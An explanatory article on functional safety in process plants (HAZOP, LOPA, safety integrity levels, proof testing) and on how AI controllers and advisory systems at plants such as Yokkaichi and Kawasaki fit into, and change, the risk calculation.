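# AI in process plants: how layers of protection analysis, safety instrumented functions and SIL assessment limit what it may do

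## How does a process plant decide how much protection a hazard needs?

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works, gas terminals and offshore platforms, make their products by heating, pressurising, mixing and reacting materials. Many hold enough flammable or toxic material to kill a large number of people in one accident. Engineers keep such accidents rare partly through functional safety, the discipline concerned with automatic systems that detect a dangerous condition and act on it. These plants now use AI software to advise operators or adjust the controls. Before it is installed, engineers have usually worked out how much protection each hazard needs and which equipment supplies it. That earlier work largely determines what the AI may do.

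The work follows a fixed order called the safety lifecycle. A team looks for ways the process can go wrong. For each serious one, engineers estimate how often it would lead to an accident, compare the estimate with a target, and add protection until the estimate meets the target. They write down what each automatic safety function must do, build it, check it, and keep testing it for as long as the plant runs. In *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) counts 16 phases in the best-known version of the lifecycle, from first concept to decommissioning. The operating phase can last 30 years or more.

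### The layers around a process

Plants rarely rely on one safeguard against a major hazard. Suppose pressure starts to build up in a vessel. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, describes the safeguards in the order they act.

The basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control system that runs the plant, acts first. It measures the pressure and moves a valve to hold the pressure at a set point. If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator has some time to step in, perhaps by closing a valve from the control room or by hand. At a higher pressure, the safety instrumented system (SIS) acts. This is a separate system of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state. Each of its tasks, such as closing the feed valve at high pressure, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). If the SIF fails too, a relief valve opens and sends gas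 to the flare. In the common spring-loaded type, the gas pressure itself pushes the valve open. Such a valve performs a safety function, but it is not a SIF, because nothing electrical or electronic takes part in opening it.

Other layers limit the damage once gas has escaped. They include gas detectors, emergency shutdown of the whole site, dikes, firefighting and evacuation.

The layers are less separate in practice than in a diagram. Operators usually read their alarms on BPCS screens and often act through the BPCS too, so Lundteigen does not regard the control system and the operator as fully independent. The SIFs inside one SIS share a logic controller. Engineers generally accept this because each SIF responds to a different scenario, and two scenarios seldom arise at once. Large plants spread their safety functions over several systems so that one failed controller cannot disable process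 shutdown, emergency shutdown and fire detection together.

### Two standards, and the editions that apply

Before the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems, because software was harder to verify than wiring and easier to alter, and its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) addressed these concerns in IEC 61508, first published in 1998. It is the general standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. Its main users are manufacturers, who develop sensors and controllers to its requirements and then have them certified by an outside body such as TÜV or exida.

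IEC 61511 is the standard for process plants. It grew out of a 1996 American standard, ISA S84, and became an IEC standard in 2003 (Generowicz, 2016, *Functional safety*). Plant owners and engineering companies use it to assemble a safety instrumented system (SIS) from devices that already have an IEC 61508 certificate or a documented record of earlier use. It also applies to those who operate the system, while IEC 61508 is mainly for device makers.

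The requirements of IEC 61511 are in Part 1, and the current version is the second edition, from 2016, with an amendment from 2017. The responsible committee intends to leave that text unchanged until 2028, the amendment's stability date (IEC, 2017). "IEC 61511:2026 SER", on sale since February 2026, is a discounted pack of the existing documents, which date from 2016 to 2020 (IEC, 2026), though a buyer could easily mistake it for a new edition.

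The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, still applies, but a third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project record (2026).

### Finding the scenario

The usual way to find hazards in a process plant is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A facilitator leads a team of people who know the equipment, its operation and its maintenance through the piping and instrument drawings, one section of the plant at a time. For each section, the team combines a process parameter (flow, pressure, temperature, level) with a guideword (no, more, less, reverse) to identify a possible deviation. For example, "more" and "pressure" give high pressure. The team then works out what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and which safeguards already exist.

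Lundteigen fills in one row for a vessel that separates gas from liquid. The deviation is high pressure, caused by an outlet control valve that closes when it should not. The consequence is overpressure and an explosion. The existing barriers are the control system, a shutdown function that closes the inlet valve, and a relief valve. Frequency and severity both score five out of five, so the team recommends an alarm with operator intervention, asks for a calculation to decide whether the vessel needs further protection, and names the person responsible for follow-up.

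A HAZOP begins with a deviation in the process and traces its causes and consequences, whereas failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a component, such as a pressure transmitter. Engineers list every way the component can fail and record the effects of each failure. The logic controller can easily recognise a transmitter output that drops to zero as a fault, but an output frozen at a normal-looking value is much worse because it hides a rise in the real pressure. FMEA is good at this kind of detail, but it can miss dangerous combinations of components that are each working as designed. Plants therefore tend to use HAZOP for the process and FMEA for the devices.

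### Setting the target

A HAZOP row shows that a scenario is serious. To decide how much protection is enough, the company has to choose a target. Lundteigen points out that this is uncomfortable, because any figure above zero implies that some deaths are acceptable, however rare. Offshore oil and gas companies often accept losing a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. For a single hazardous event that could lead to such a loss, they typically set the limit ten times lower, at once in 100,000 years.

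Some regulators also require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that originated in Britain. The company may not run the process if the risk is above an upper limit, and it isn't expected to reduce the risk further once it is below a much lower limit. Between the two limits, it must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A plant that has met its numerical target may therefore still have to fit a cheap extra safeguard.

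### LOPA and the vessel example

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) compares the scenario's estimated frequency with the target frequency. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed the method. LOPA needs three kinds of input. The first is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, the failure or error that starts the scenario. The second is each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the layer fails when it has to act (a "demand"). The third is the target frequency.

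For a single initiating event, Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the calculation as a plain product:

**accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ**

The inverse of a PFD is the risk reduction factor (RRF). A layer with a PFD of 0.01 fails once in a hundred demands, so it makes the accident a hundred times rarer, and its RRF is 100.

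This example, which later calculations will reuse, applies the formula to a vessel that holds flammable gas under pressure. The figures are round and illustrative. A control loop in the BPCS keeps the pressure steady, and the initiating event is a failure of that loop, which happens once in ten years. Three layers can prevent the failure from bursting the vessel: an operator who responds to an alarm on a separate sensor, a relief valve, and a SIF that closes the feed valve at high pressure. The company will tolerate a burst once in 100,000 years.

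| Step in the vessel example | Value | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control loop fails | 0.1 per year | 0.1 |
| Operator response to the alarm fails | PFD 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails | PFD 0.01 | 0.0001 (100 in a million) |
| SIF fails | PFD 0.05 | 0.000005 (5 in a million) |
| Target | | 0.00001 (10 in a million) |

The table lists the SIF last, although in a real upset it would act before the relief valve. The order doesn't change the result of the multiplication, and putting the SIF last also shows the frequency without it. The alarm and the relief valve alone reduce the frequency to 100 in a million per year, ten times the maximum the company tolerates, so the SIF needs an RRF of at least 10. With a PFD of 0.05, its RRF is 20, which reduces the frequency to 5 in a million per year, half the maximum. That margin is thin because engineers mostly round the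 method's inputs to the nearest power of ten.

The BPCS is not listed among the layers because its failure starts this scenario, and it cannot also count as protection against it. When something else starts a scenario, Lundteigen allows the BPCS a PFD of 0.1 at best, reasoning that nobody can argue that an ordinary control system is more reliable than the weakest permitted SIF. The alarm has its own sensor for a similar reason. If the control loop failed because its pressure sensor stuck, an alarm on the same sensor would not sound.

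The formula assumes this kind of independence. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 is valid only if the alarm's failure doesn't change the relief valve's chance of failing, and only if the initiating event disables neither of them. A common cause failure, one fault that disables several layers together, makes the true frequency higher than the product, sometimes much higher. When dependencies between layers are too significant to ignore, Jahanian advises replacing LOPA with a fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back through combinations of basic failures and can include shared ones. Fault trees need specialised software and trained users, which partly explains why plants use LOPA so widely. A safeguard must pass certain tests before it counts as an independent protection layer, and these tests are meant to ensure that simple multiplication gives an accurate result.

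The vessel example also has only one initiating event. Real vessels have several, perhaps a blocked outlet, a nearby fire or an operator's mistake. Each gets its own row with its own layers, and the company adds up the rows and compares the total with the target. Lundteigen works through a LOPA of this kind for an overpressured tank. With the planned safeguards, the total was one accident in 833 years, while the criterion was one in 10,000 years. Adding a SIF that opens valves to the flare, with a PFD of 0.05, reduced the total to one in about 16,700 years.

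### What a safety integrity level adds

Once the SIF has a required PFD, engineers convert this to a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, which includes most of those in process plants.

| SIL | PFD | RRF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
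| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The SIF in the vessel example, with a PFD of 0.05, falls in SIL 1. A required PFD exactly on the boundary between two levels normally gets the stricter one, so Lundteigen assigns SIL 2 to a function that needs a PFD of 0.01. For functions that act more often or continuously, IEC 61508 uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead of the PFD. SIL 1 then means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

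Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2 because higher levels are expensive and other safeguards can provide part of the risk reduction. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank whose risk must be reduced by a factor of 2,000. A single safety instrumented function (SIF) could do this alone, but only with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. A SIF with a PFD of 0.01, combined with another safeguard at 0.05, gives the same reduction and is much easier to build and maintain. Railway signalling often needs SIL 4 because no other layer backs up the signal.

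Engineers use a safety integrity level (SIL) as well as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) because the PFD describes random hardware failure much better than it describes mistakes. With enough transmitters and valves in service, engineers can estimate how often transmitters drift and valves stick. A wrong trip point in the specification, or an actuator too weak to close its valve against full pressure, has no comparable failure rate. These are systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, design, installation or use. The function fails every time the relevant condition arises, and a second identical device fails along with the first. Software faults are also systematic, because software does not wear out.

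A SIL covers both. On the hardware side, the SIF must reach its PFD and have a minimum of redundancy, whatever the calculation shows. Lundteigen treats this minimum as a check on optimistic failure rates, which can make almost any design look good on paper. The amount of redundancy depends partly on how well engineers understand the device. Type A devices have well-known failure modes, predictable behaviour when they fail, and enough failure data. A device that misses any of these conditions is type B, as controllers and smart sensors usually are because of their software. If 85 per cent of a type B transmitter's failures either lead to the safe state or are detected by its own diagnostics, it may be used alone in a SIL 1 function such as the one on the vessel, but a SIL 2 function needs at least two.

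The SIL determines how rigorous the work must be to guard against systematic error. Project management and documentation are mandatory at every SIL, but they must be more effective at SIL 3 and SIL 4. For software, IEC 61508 highly recommends automated or systematic checking of error-prone code at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at lower levels. The manual for one of ABB's safety controllers bars loops from safety programs written in one common programming language and limits another language to SIL 2. These restrictions keep the program simple enough for people to verify in full.

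A low failure count is therefore never enough to establish a SIL. Somebody must also show how the function came to be designed the way it is. According to IEC, the coming edition of IEC 61508 makes this distinction clearer by separating the SIL that a function requires from the "systematic capability" that a device has achieved.

### Specification, verification and proof tests

The results go into the safety requirements specification (SRS), which records what each SIF must do, how fast, how reliably and under which conditions. Engineers must write it before detailed design of the SIS begins and keep it current until the plant closes. For the vessel, the SRS would specify the sensor, trip point, valve and time limit for the function that must meet the PFD of 0.05 on the LOPA sheet.

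Verification checks each design stage against the one before it, and validation tests the installed system in the plant. Independent assessors, often from an outside company, also review the work. Lundteigen lists five points in the lifecycle for these functional safety assessments. The assessment just before start-up is mandatory, as are repeat assessments during operation, perhaps every five years.

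The repeats matter because a SIF rarely has to act. On the vessel, the control loop fails once in ten years and the operator catches nine upsets out of ten, so the SIF is needed about once a century. Without proof tests to find hidden failures, a valve that seized in its second year could stay seized for decades before anyone noticed. To test a pressure transmitter, technicians shut it off from the process with a manual valve, and control-room operators block the SIF's output so that the test does not stop production. The technicians then pump the transmitter's tubing up to the trip pressure, and the operators confirm that the logic controller registers the right value and responds. While the block is in place, the vessel has one less layer of protection, so the operators must track how long the block lasts and have another measure ready.

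The test interval enters the PFD directly. For a single device, a common approximation is

**PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2**

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test reveals and T is the time between tests. A device that fails just after a test stays broken for the whole interval, one that fails just before the next test stays broken for almost none of it, and the average is half. Treat the vessel's SIF as one device with a hidden dangerous failure once in ten years. Yearly tests give 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or the 0.05 of the LOPA. If the plant stretches the interval to two years to save money, the PFD rises to about 0.1. The frequency of a burst climbs to 10 in a million per year, which uses up the whole margin, and the function drops out of SIL 1 although nobody has touched the equipment.

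Engineers check the failure rate as well as the test interval. They classify the failures found in tests and daily operation, recalculate the rates, and use them to update the PFD. If the result is worse than the SIL requires, they can test more often, though Lundteigen notes that this only compensates for an unreliable device and does not improve it. A technician who pressurises a transmitter to its specified trip point learns whether it trips there, but not whether the trip point is right. Engineers address that in the hazard analysis, which they may need to revisit when someone proposes changing a trip point or installing a transmitter with a different measuring range.

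## What does AI do in process plants today?

Nearly all the AI now running in process plants works on the control side rather than the safety side. It reads the plant's measurements and either informs people or adjusts the process itself. How much it may do without human approval varies widely from plant to plant and is hard to tell from the label "AI".

### Trained models and older automation

Under some official definitions, plants have run on AI for decades. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) uses a definition found in several international standards, the capability of an engineered system to acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills. It concludes that the basic process control system, the alarms, the safety instrumented system and emergency shutdown all qualify. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the secure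 integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with agencies from five other countries. This guidance counts ladder logic, the relay-style programs common in industrial controllers, as AI that does not learn. It also counts some safety instrumented systems, which would mean that AI has been part of safety functions since programmable controllers replaced relays.

Engineers who argue about AI in safety systems usually mean trained models, whose behaviour comes from data or simulated practice rather than written rules. These differ from the two older methods that run most plants, PID control and advanced process control (APC). PID control corrects a valve according to the size of the gap between a measurement and its set point, the gap's history and how fast it is changing. APC works one level up, using a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and continually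 giving the PID loops new set points. Software was therefore changing set points without human approval well before machine learning arrived. The boundary between APC and trained models is also blurred, since Wen groups model predictive control, a common form of APC, with controllers based on machine learning.

Language models generate text in reply to a prompt, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models close to the equipment and language models mostly in the business network, working on exported data. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A plant can't tell from the word "agent" which kind of AI it is buying. Yokogawa, a Japanese control system supplier, uses the word for trained controllers that move valves, while the American company ControlRooms uses it for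 software that drafts shift reports.

### Sorting the uses by authority

It is more informative to ask how directly the AI's output reaches the process.

| Use | What the AI reads | What it writes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Copies of process data and maintenance records | Forecasts, alerts and reports | Staff, by ignoring it |
| Advice | Live process data | Suggested settings on a screen | The operator, by not acting |
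| Set points | Live process data | Targets for control loops, within bounds | The operator, by taking back the set point |
| Valves | Live process data | Valve positions | The operator, by returning to ordinary control |
| Inside a SIF | The SIF's own sensor signals | The decision to trip, or part of it | Nobody during a demand; otherwise only through a controlled block |

Analysis and advice are advisory functions, because their output reaches the process only through a person. An AI that writes set points or moves valves performs a control function, because no person approves each step. A safety instrumented system can still override a control function by shutting the process down, but only if the system is independent of the AI and has a safety instrumented function for that situation.

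### Analysis and advice

Predictive maintenance is a typical analytical use. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a hypothetical model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead from sensor and repair records. They recommend that the plant push data out to such a model, so that the model has no standing connection back into the control network. Engineers also use AI away from the running process, for example to help write hazard studies.

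In September 2026, ControlRooms launched four agents that combine analysis with advice. One learns the normal pattern across thousands of process variables and flags departures before the conventional alarms sound. A second uses engineering documents and operating procedures to suggest a remedy, a third records operators' spoken or typed observations, and the fourth drafts the handover to the next shift. The press release, Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, cites more than 30 plants but names none. Its main financial figure, an extra $25 million in yearly earnings by 2030, is a projection by an unnamed customer. ControlRooms does not say the agents can write to the control system, and it does not discuss the SIS.

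Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, has published more about COMPAS, the advisory system it uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Among other tasks, COMPAS helps operators separate 1-butene from a mixture of very similar molecules, which takes a lot of energy. Operating records cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, so the team first built a physical simulation and checked it against real data. They then ran more than a million scenarios through it and trained AI models on the results. The trained models reproduce the simulation's results in a fraction of a second, far faster than the simulation itself. Operators see a recommended way of running the plant on a dashboard and decide whether to follow it. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product had fallen by about 6 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 per cent. The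 team hopes for savings of 9 to 18 per cent in the long term. Evonik describes no connection between COMPAS and the safety system at either site.

Advice can still contribute to an accident. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report by the assurance company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator, includes advisory and planning software among "safety-related systems" because a wrong output can lead someone to a wrong decision. It also cites research showing that as a system becomes more capable and complex, its users become worse at understanding its limits and monitoring it. Operators who have the right to refuse advice may therefore fail to recognize when they should.

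### Set points, and an unclear case

Yokogawa's (2022) classification of industrial AI includes a use in which the AI enters set points in place of the operator, for loops that PID or APC already controls. This gives a trained model roughly the authority that APC has had for years. The PID loop still moves the valve, and engineers can limit the range of set points it accepts.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition probably belongs here or one step further, but the public descriptions are not detailed enough to tell which. Honeywell (2026) introduced the product on 9 June as a control system platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Honeywell does not specify whether those decisions change set points, move valves or both, or how an operator would overrule them. In several pilots, the platform predicted alarms an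 average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead.

The live demonstration took place at the petrochemical producer Borouge's complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Borouge had announced in January, in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), that the proof of concept was complete after trials in 2025. The announcement lists potential gains of up to 20 per cent in efficiency, and potential reductions of 20 per cent in downtime and up to 15 per cent in operating costs. Honeywell's head of process automation speaks of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", whereas Borouge says it will next demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to scale it up. Borouge's account is the safer guide to the project's progress. Both companies promise better safety, but neither explains how the AI relates to the SIS at Ruwais.

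### Moving valves directly

The best-documented use of AI for control is on a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began in 2020 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID and APC had not managed to do this, partly because rain and snow disturbed the column.

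Yokogawa trained a controller for the column entirely on a simulator, using reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives a score for the results and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. Engineers then checked the controller's choices against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. For the next six months, the AI only proposed valve settings, which operators reviewed and typed in if they accepted them. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, described this stage at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. Control Global covered the conference, with Yokogawa's sponsorship, in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

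On 17 January 2022 the team let the AI set the valves itself. It ran continuously for 35 days, and Sakura says that nobody had to take over and no product missed its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

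The plant formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of control. According to a joint release with the owner, Yokogawa (2023), steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control. Sakura says the AI has now run for more than four years, or around 40,000 hours at most, without a problem related to the model. That is a good record for a controller. Nobody has claimed a SIL for this AI, and the record would be too short to demonstrate even SIL 1 for a continuously acting function, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

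The accounts differ on whether the model changed after a shutdown, which matters to anyone who has to approve changes. The 2023 release lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to Yokogawa's customer story, a new version of the model went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two may refer to different shutdowns.

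The companies at Yokkaichi have also disclosed the most about safety. Rule-based limits constrain the AI, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop the AI and return to ordinary control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Some of the interlocks are part of the control system, which Yokogawa says works with separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. Plant staff confirm that the site has safety instrumentation. The companies have not published the column's LOPA or said whether they revised it when the AI took over control.

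Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated controllers of the same type at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas using amine, a chemical solvent. Engineers trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would still apply. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam use and about 5 per cent in power use, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The Aramco executive quoted in the article gives no figures.

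A separate Japanese project uses AI to control a larger unit. ENEOS Corporation, from the same group as the Yokkaichi plant's owner, worked with the AI company Preferred Networks on the crude oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery, which has as many as 930 sensors. ENEOS (2024) reports that since January 2024 the AI has tracked 24 key operating factors and adjusted 13 valves at once, including when the refinery switches from one crude oil to another. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists this unit and a butadiene extraction unit at Kawasaki as in regular operation. ENEOS, which owns the plant and also plans to sell the software, claims better stability and efficiency than manual operation but gives no figures. It also doesn't describe how operators can stop the AI or how the AI relates to the safety system.

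AI has advanced further in these cases than some specialists expected. In December 2024, Markussen and colleagues expected the petroleum sector to use AI for advice in the short term and for control only in the longer term. By then, AI had been controlling the Kawasaki unit for most of a year. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that a panel of industrial software suppliers considered the Middle East furthest along in adopting industrial AI and North American companies more cautious, partly because earlier digital experiments had disappointed them.

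CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The risk depends on how fast the process changes. A column that people once adjusted every 15 minutes probably gives operators some time to respond, but a fast chemical reaction might not.

### Inside a safety function

Markussen and colleagues at DNV explain why AI already operates valves but is not yet used in SIFs. Because plants keep control and safety separate, the requirements for developing and checking control software are not particularly strict. The standards for safety functions are very strict, and anyone who wanted to use AI in one would face a heavy burden of proof. Markussen and colleagues therefore expect no such use in the near future. They can imagine that AI might later trigger a safety function that only a person can trigger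 today, in addition to that person. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, foresee AI as part of a SIF only "in rare cases". Using AI this way would require extra lifecycle phases, from preparing training data to watching for changes in the input, that existing functional safety standards do not cover.

No public account appears to name a process plant where a trained model decides whether a SIF trips. But at least one sensor, the FL4000H flame detector, contains a trained model. It measures infrared light at several wavelengths, and a neural network classifies the signal as a flame or as something harmless, such as arc welding or a hot object. General Monitors' brochure *FL4000H Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detector* (2017) recommends the device for refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms. FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508*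 (2024), first issued in 2009, declares a single detector fit for use in SIL 1, 2 and 3 functions that act on demand. The conditions include a proof test every 90 days and use of the analogue output only.

A small neural network may therefore already be working inside SIFs at some plants, although neither document names one. The network only judges whether a pattern of infrared light comes from a flame, and a plant can leave the shutdown decision to conventional logic in the safety controller.

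## What happens to the risk calculation when an AI can cause the upset?

An AI controller with no connection to any safety function can still make an accident more likely. A bad set point can start an upset, a disturbance that pushes the process outside its normal limits, and the protection layers then have to stop it. Engineers therefore treat the AI as one more cause in the hazard study, estimate how often it will start an upset, and rerun the LOPA with that figure.

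Suppose the plant with the pressurised vessel installs an AI that adjusts the pressure loop's set point every few minutes to pass more gas through. On the original LOPA sheet, only a failure of the loop could start the scenario. Now the loop can work correctly and still hold the vessel at the wrong pressure if the AI gives it a wrong set point.

### The AI in the HAZOP and the FMEA

HAZOP needs little change to cover this. Lundteigen notes that engineers already use it on software logic and control loops, because it suits most things that flow, including data. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) treats each function of a learning-enabled system as a node, the HAZOP term for a section under study, with attributes in place of pressure or flow. When an AI writes a set point in a process plant, the AI is the node and the set point is the attribute.

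| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect on the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Set point too high | Conditions outside the training data | Pressure sits close to the alarm, so a small disturbance reaches the trip |
| Less | Set point too low | A sensor that reads high | Gas may flow back from downstream equipment |
| Late | Right value, too late | Slow network or computation | A surge of feed arrives before the loop has made room for it |
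| No | No new value, so the old one stays | Server or connection fails | The loop holds a pressure that suited earlier conditions |
| As well as | Set point oscillates | The AI and the loop each react to the other's corrections | Pressure swings, and the valve wears |
| Other than | Right value for another operating mode | No signal tells the AI that start-up has begun | A normal-looking pressure at a time when the vessel cannot safely take it |

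Fixed limits on the set point would block the worst cases in the first two rows but not the last, where the value lies inside the normal range. To find that deviation, the team needs someone who knows which operating modes the training data covered. The data probably covered abnormal operation poorly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the Norwegian oil company Equinor point out that plants have plenty of records of normal operation and few of abnormal operation. They recommend assessing AI with the existing safety methods rather than inventing separate ones.

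The choice of guidewords is a weak point. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that no systematic method exists for adapting them to a new field, so the result depends on who chooses them. A second checklist helps. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) use one that covers control actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong order, too long or cut short. "Cut short" adds a case missing from the table, an AI that drops out halfway through a change of feed. They also apply the checklist to the people who maintain the model, and find that someone might install a new version without checking its effects.

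The number of rows also grows quickly. The AI at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery adjusts 13 valves at once. Six deviations for each valve in, say, four operating modes would make 312 rows, not counting cases where two valves move wrongly together.

FMEA examines the AI part by part. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version for AI that lists failures in data, models, interfaces and organisations, along with the causes, warning signs and controls for each failure. A few rows for the vessel might look like those below. The last two assume that the AI only advises.

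| Part | Failure | Effect | How staff might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Pressure reading freezes at a normal value | The AI keeps raising the set point | Comparison with the alarm's own sensor |
| Model | Equipment ages and no longer behaves as in training | Set points slowly get worse | A growing gap between predicted and measured pressure |
| Interface | An update changes the units | Set point wrong by a large factor | The fixed limits reject it |
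| Advice | Wrong advice, which the operator follows | The operator starts the upset by hand | A reading that doesn't come through the AI |
| Advice | Right advice does not appear | An upset with another cause goes further | Probably nothing, since the screen looks normal |

The two advisory failures go into different columns of the LOPA. Wrong advice that someone follows is an initiating event. Suppose the AI recommends a dangerous set point four times a year. If operators catch nine out of ten, the result is 0.4 upsets a year, but if they catch only half, it is 2 a year. Missing advice makes the operator less likely to respond in time to an upset that something else has caused, so it raises the PFD of the alarm layer.

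Nine out of ten may be too high. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses that success rate for operators who must act on demand in a well-designed system, with clear alarms and training, which is a different task from spotting bad advice among months of good advice. *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, reports that many companies rely on people to watch the AI and step in, and make too little use of research on how poorly people do this.

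### Giving the AI a frequency

LOPA teams usually take the frequency of an initiating event from a company list based on expert judgement and operating experience, or from a handbook of device failure rates. Neither source is likely to include a newly trained model.

Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 sets a lower limit on the dangerous failure rate that a hazard study may assume for a basic process control system (BPCS). The limit is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, which most companies round to 0.1. A plant that wants to claim a lower rate has to build and run the control function to IEC 61511. An AI that writes set points does the work of a BPCS, so the limit should apply to it as well.

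Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a long-standing member of the American committee on the standard, calls this probably the most disputed sentence in IEC 61511. He agrees with engineers who find 0.1 a year pessimistic for an ordinary loop, since even a very small plant with 100 loops would then have ten dangerous failures a year. He still defends the limit because once in 100,000 hours is also where SIL 1 begins for a control function that works continuously, so anyone who claims a better figure is claiming a SIL 1 controller and should have to prove it. Plants also tend to alter ordinary loops without management of change, the formal review that precedes a modification, which leaves more room for human error. HSE uses the same limit of once in 100,000 hours.

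Nobody can assume that 0.1 is pessimistic for an AI. That assumption rests on long experience with conventional loops, whereas much of the danger from a trained model comes from conditions that its training missed rather than from worn parts. The clause sets the lowest figure the team may use, but the right figure for a particular AI could be several times higher.

Engineers can estimate how often the AI will cause an upset from how often difficult conditions occur and how often it handles them badly. Suppose the vessel's feed changes 20 times a year, and in trials the AI chose a dangerous set point in one change out of 50. That gives 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 upsets a year. The trials can run on a simulator, or on the plant with the AI proposing set points that operators review, as at Yokkaichi. A simulator contains only the conditions that engineers thought to include, so they have to add frozen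 sensors and lost connections. Server and network failures need a separate estimate.

Trouble-free operation is weaker evidence of a low upset rate than it may seem. If an AI has caused no upset in *t* years, the data rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/*t* a year. (At exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no upset would be e⁻³, or 5 per cent.) The AI at Yokkaichi has run for at most 40,000 hours, or about 4.6 years. Even if it has never caused an upset, that record rules out only rates above about 0.65 a year. Supporting a rate of 0.1 a year would take 30 upset-free years with the same model under the same conditions. Several identical installations could accumulate those years together, but the count arguably restarts when the model is retrained. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) cites work from the early 1990s showing that testing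 alone cannot establish the reliability that critical software needs.

### The vessel with an AI

The SIF still has a PFD of 0.05 and the relief valve 0.01, and the company still tolerates 10 bursts in a million years.

| Case | Upsets per year | Alarm layer PFD | Bursts, in a million per year | PFD the SIF would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| AI causes 0.1 a year | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
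| AI causes 0.4 a year | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.02 |
| AI causes 0.4 a year and disables the alarm layer | 0.5 | 1 | 250 | 0.002 |

An AI that causes the upset at the lowest frequency companies normally assume uses up the entire margin. At 0.4 upsets a year, the vessel misses its target by a factor of 2.5. The SIF then needs a PFD of 0.02, which is still within SIL 1, and the plant could reach it by testing the same device about every five months instead of every year.

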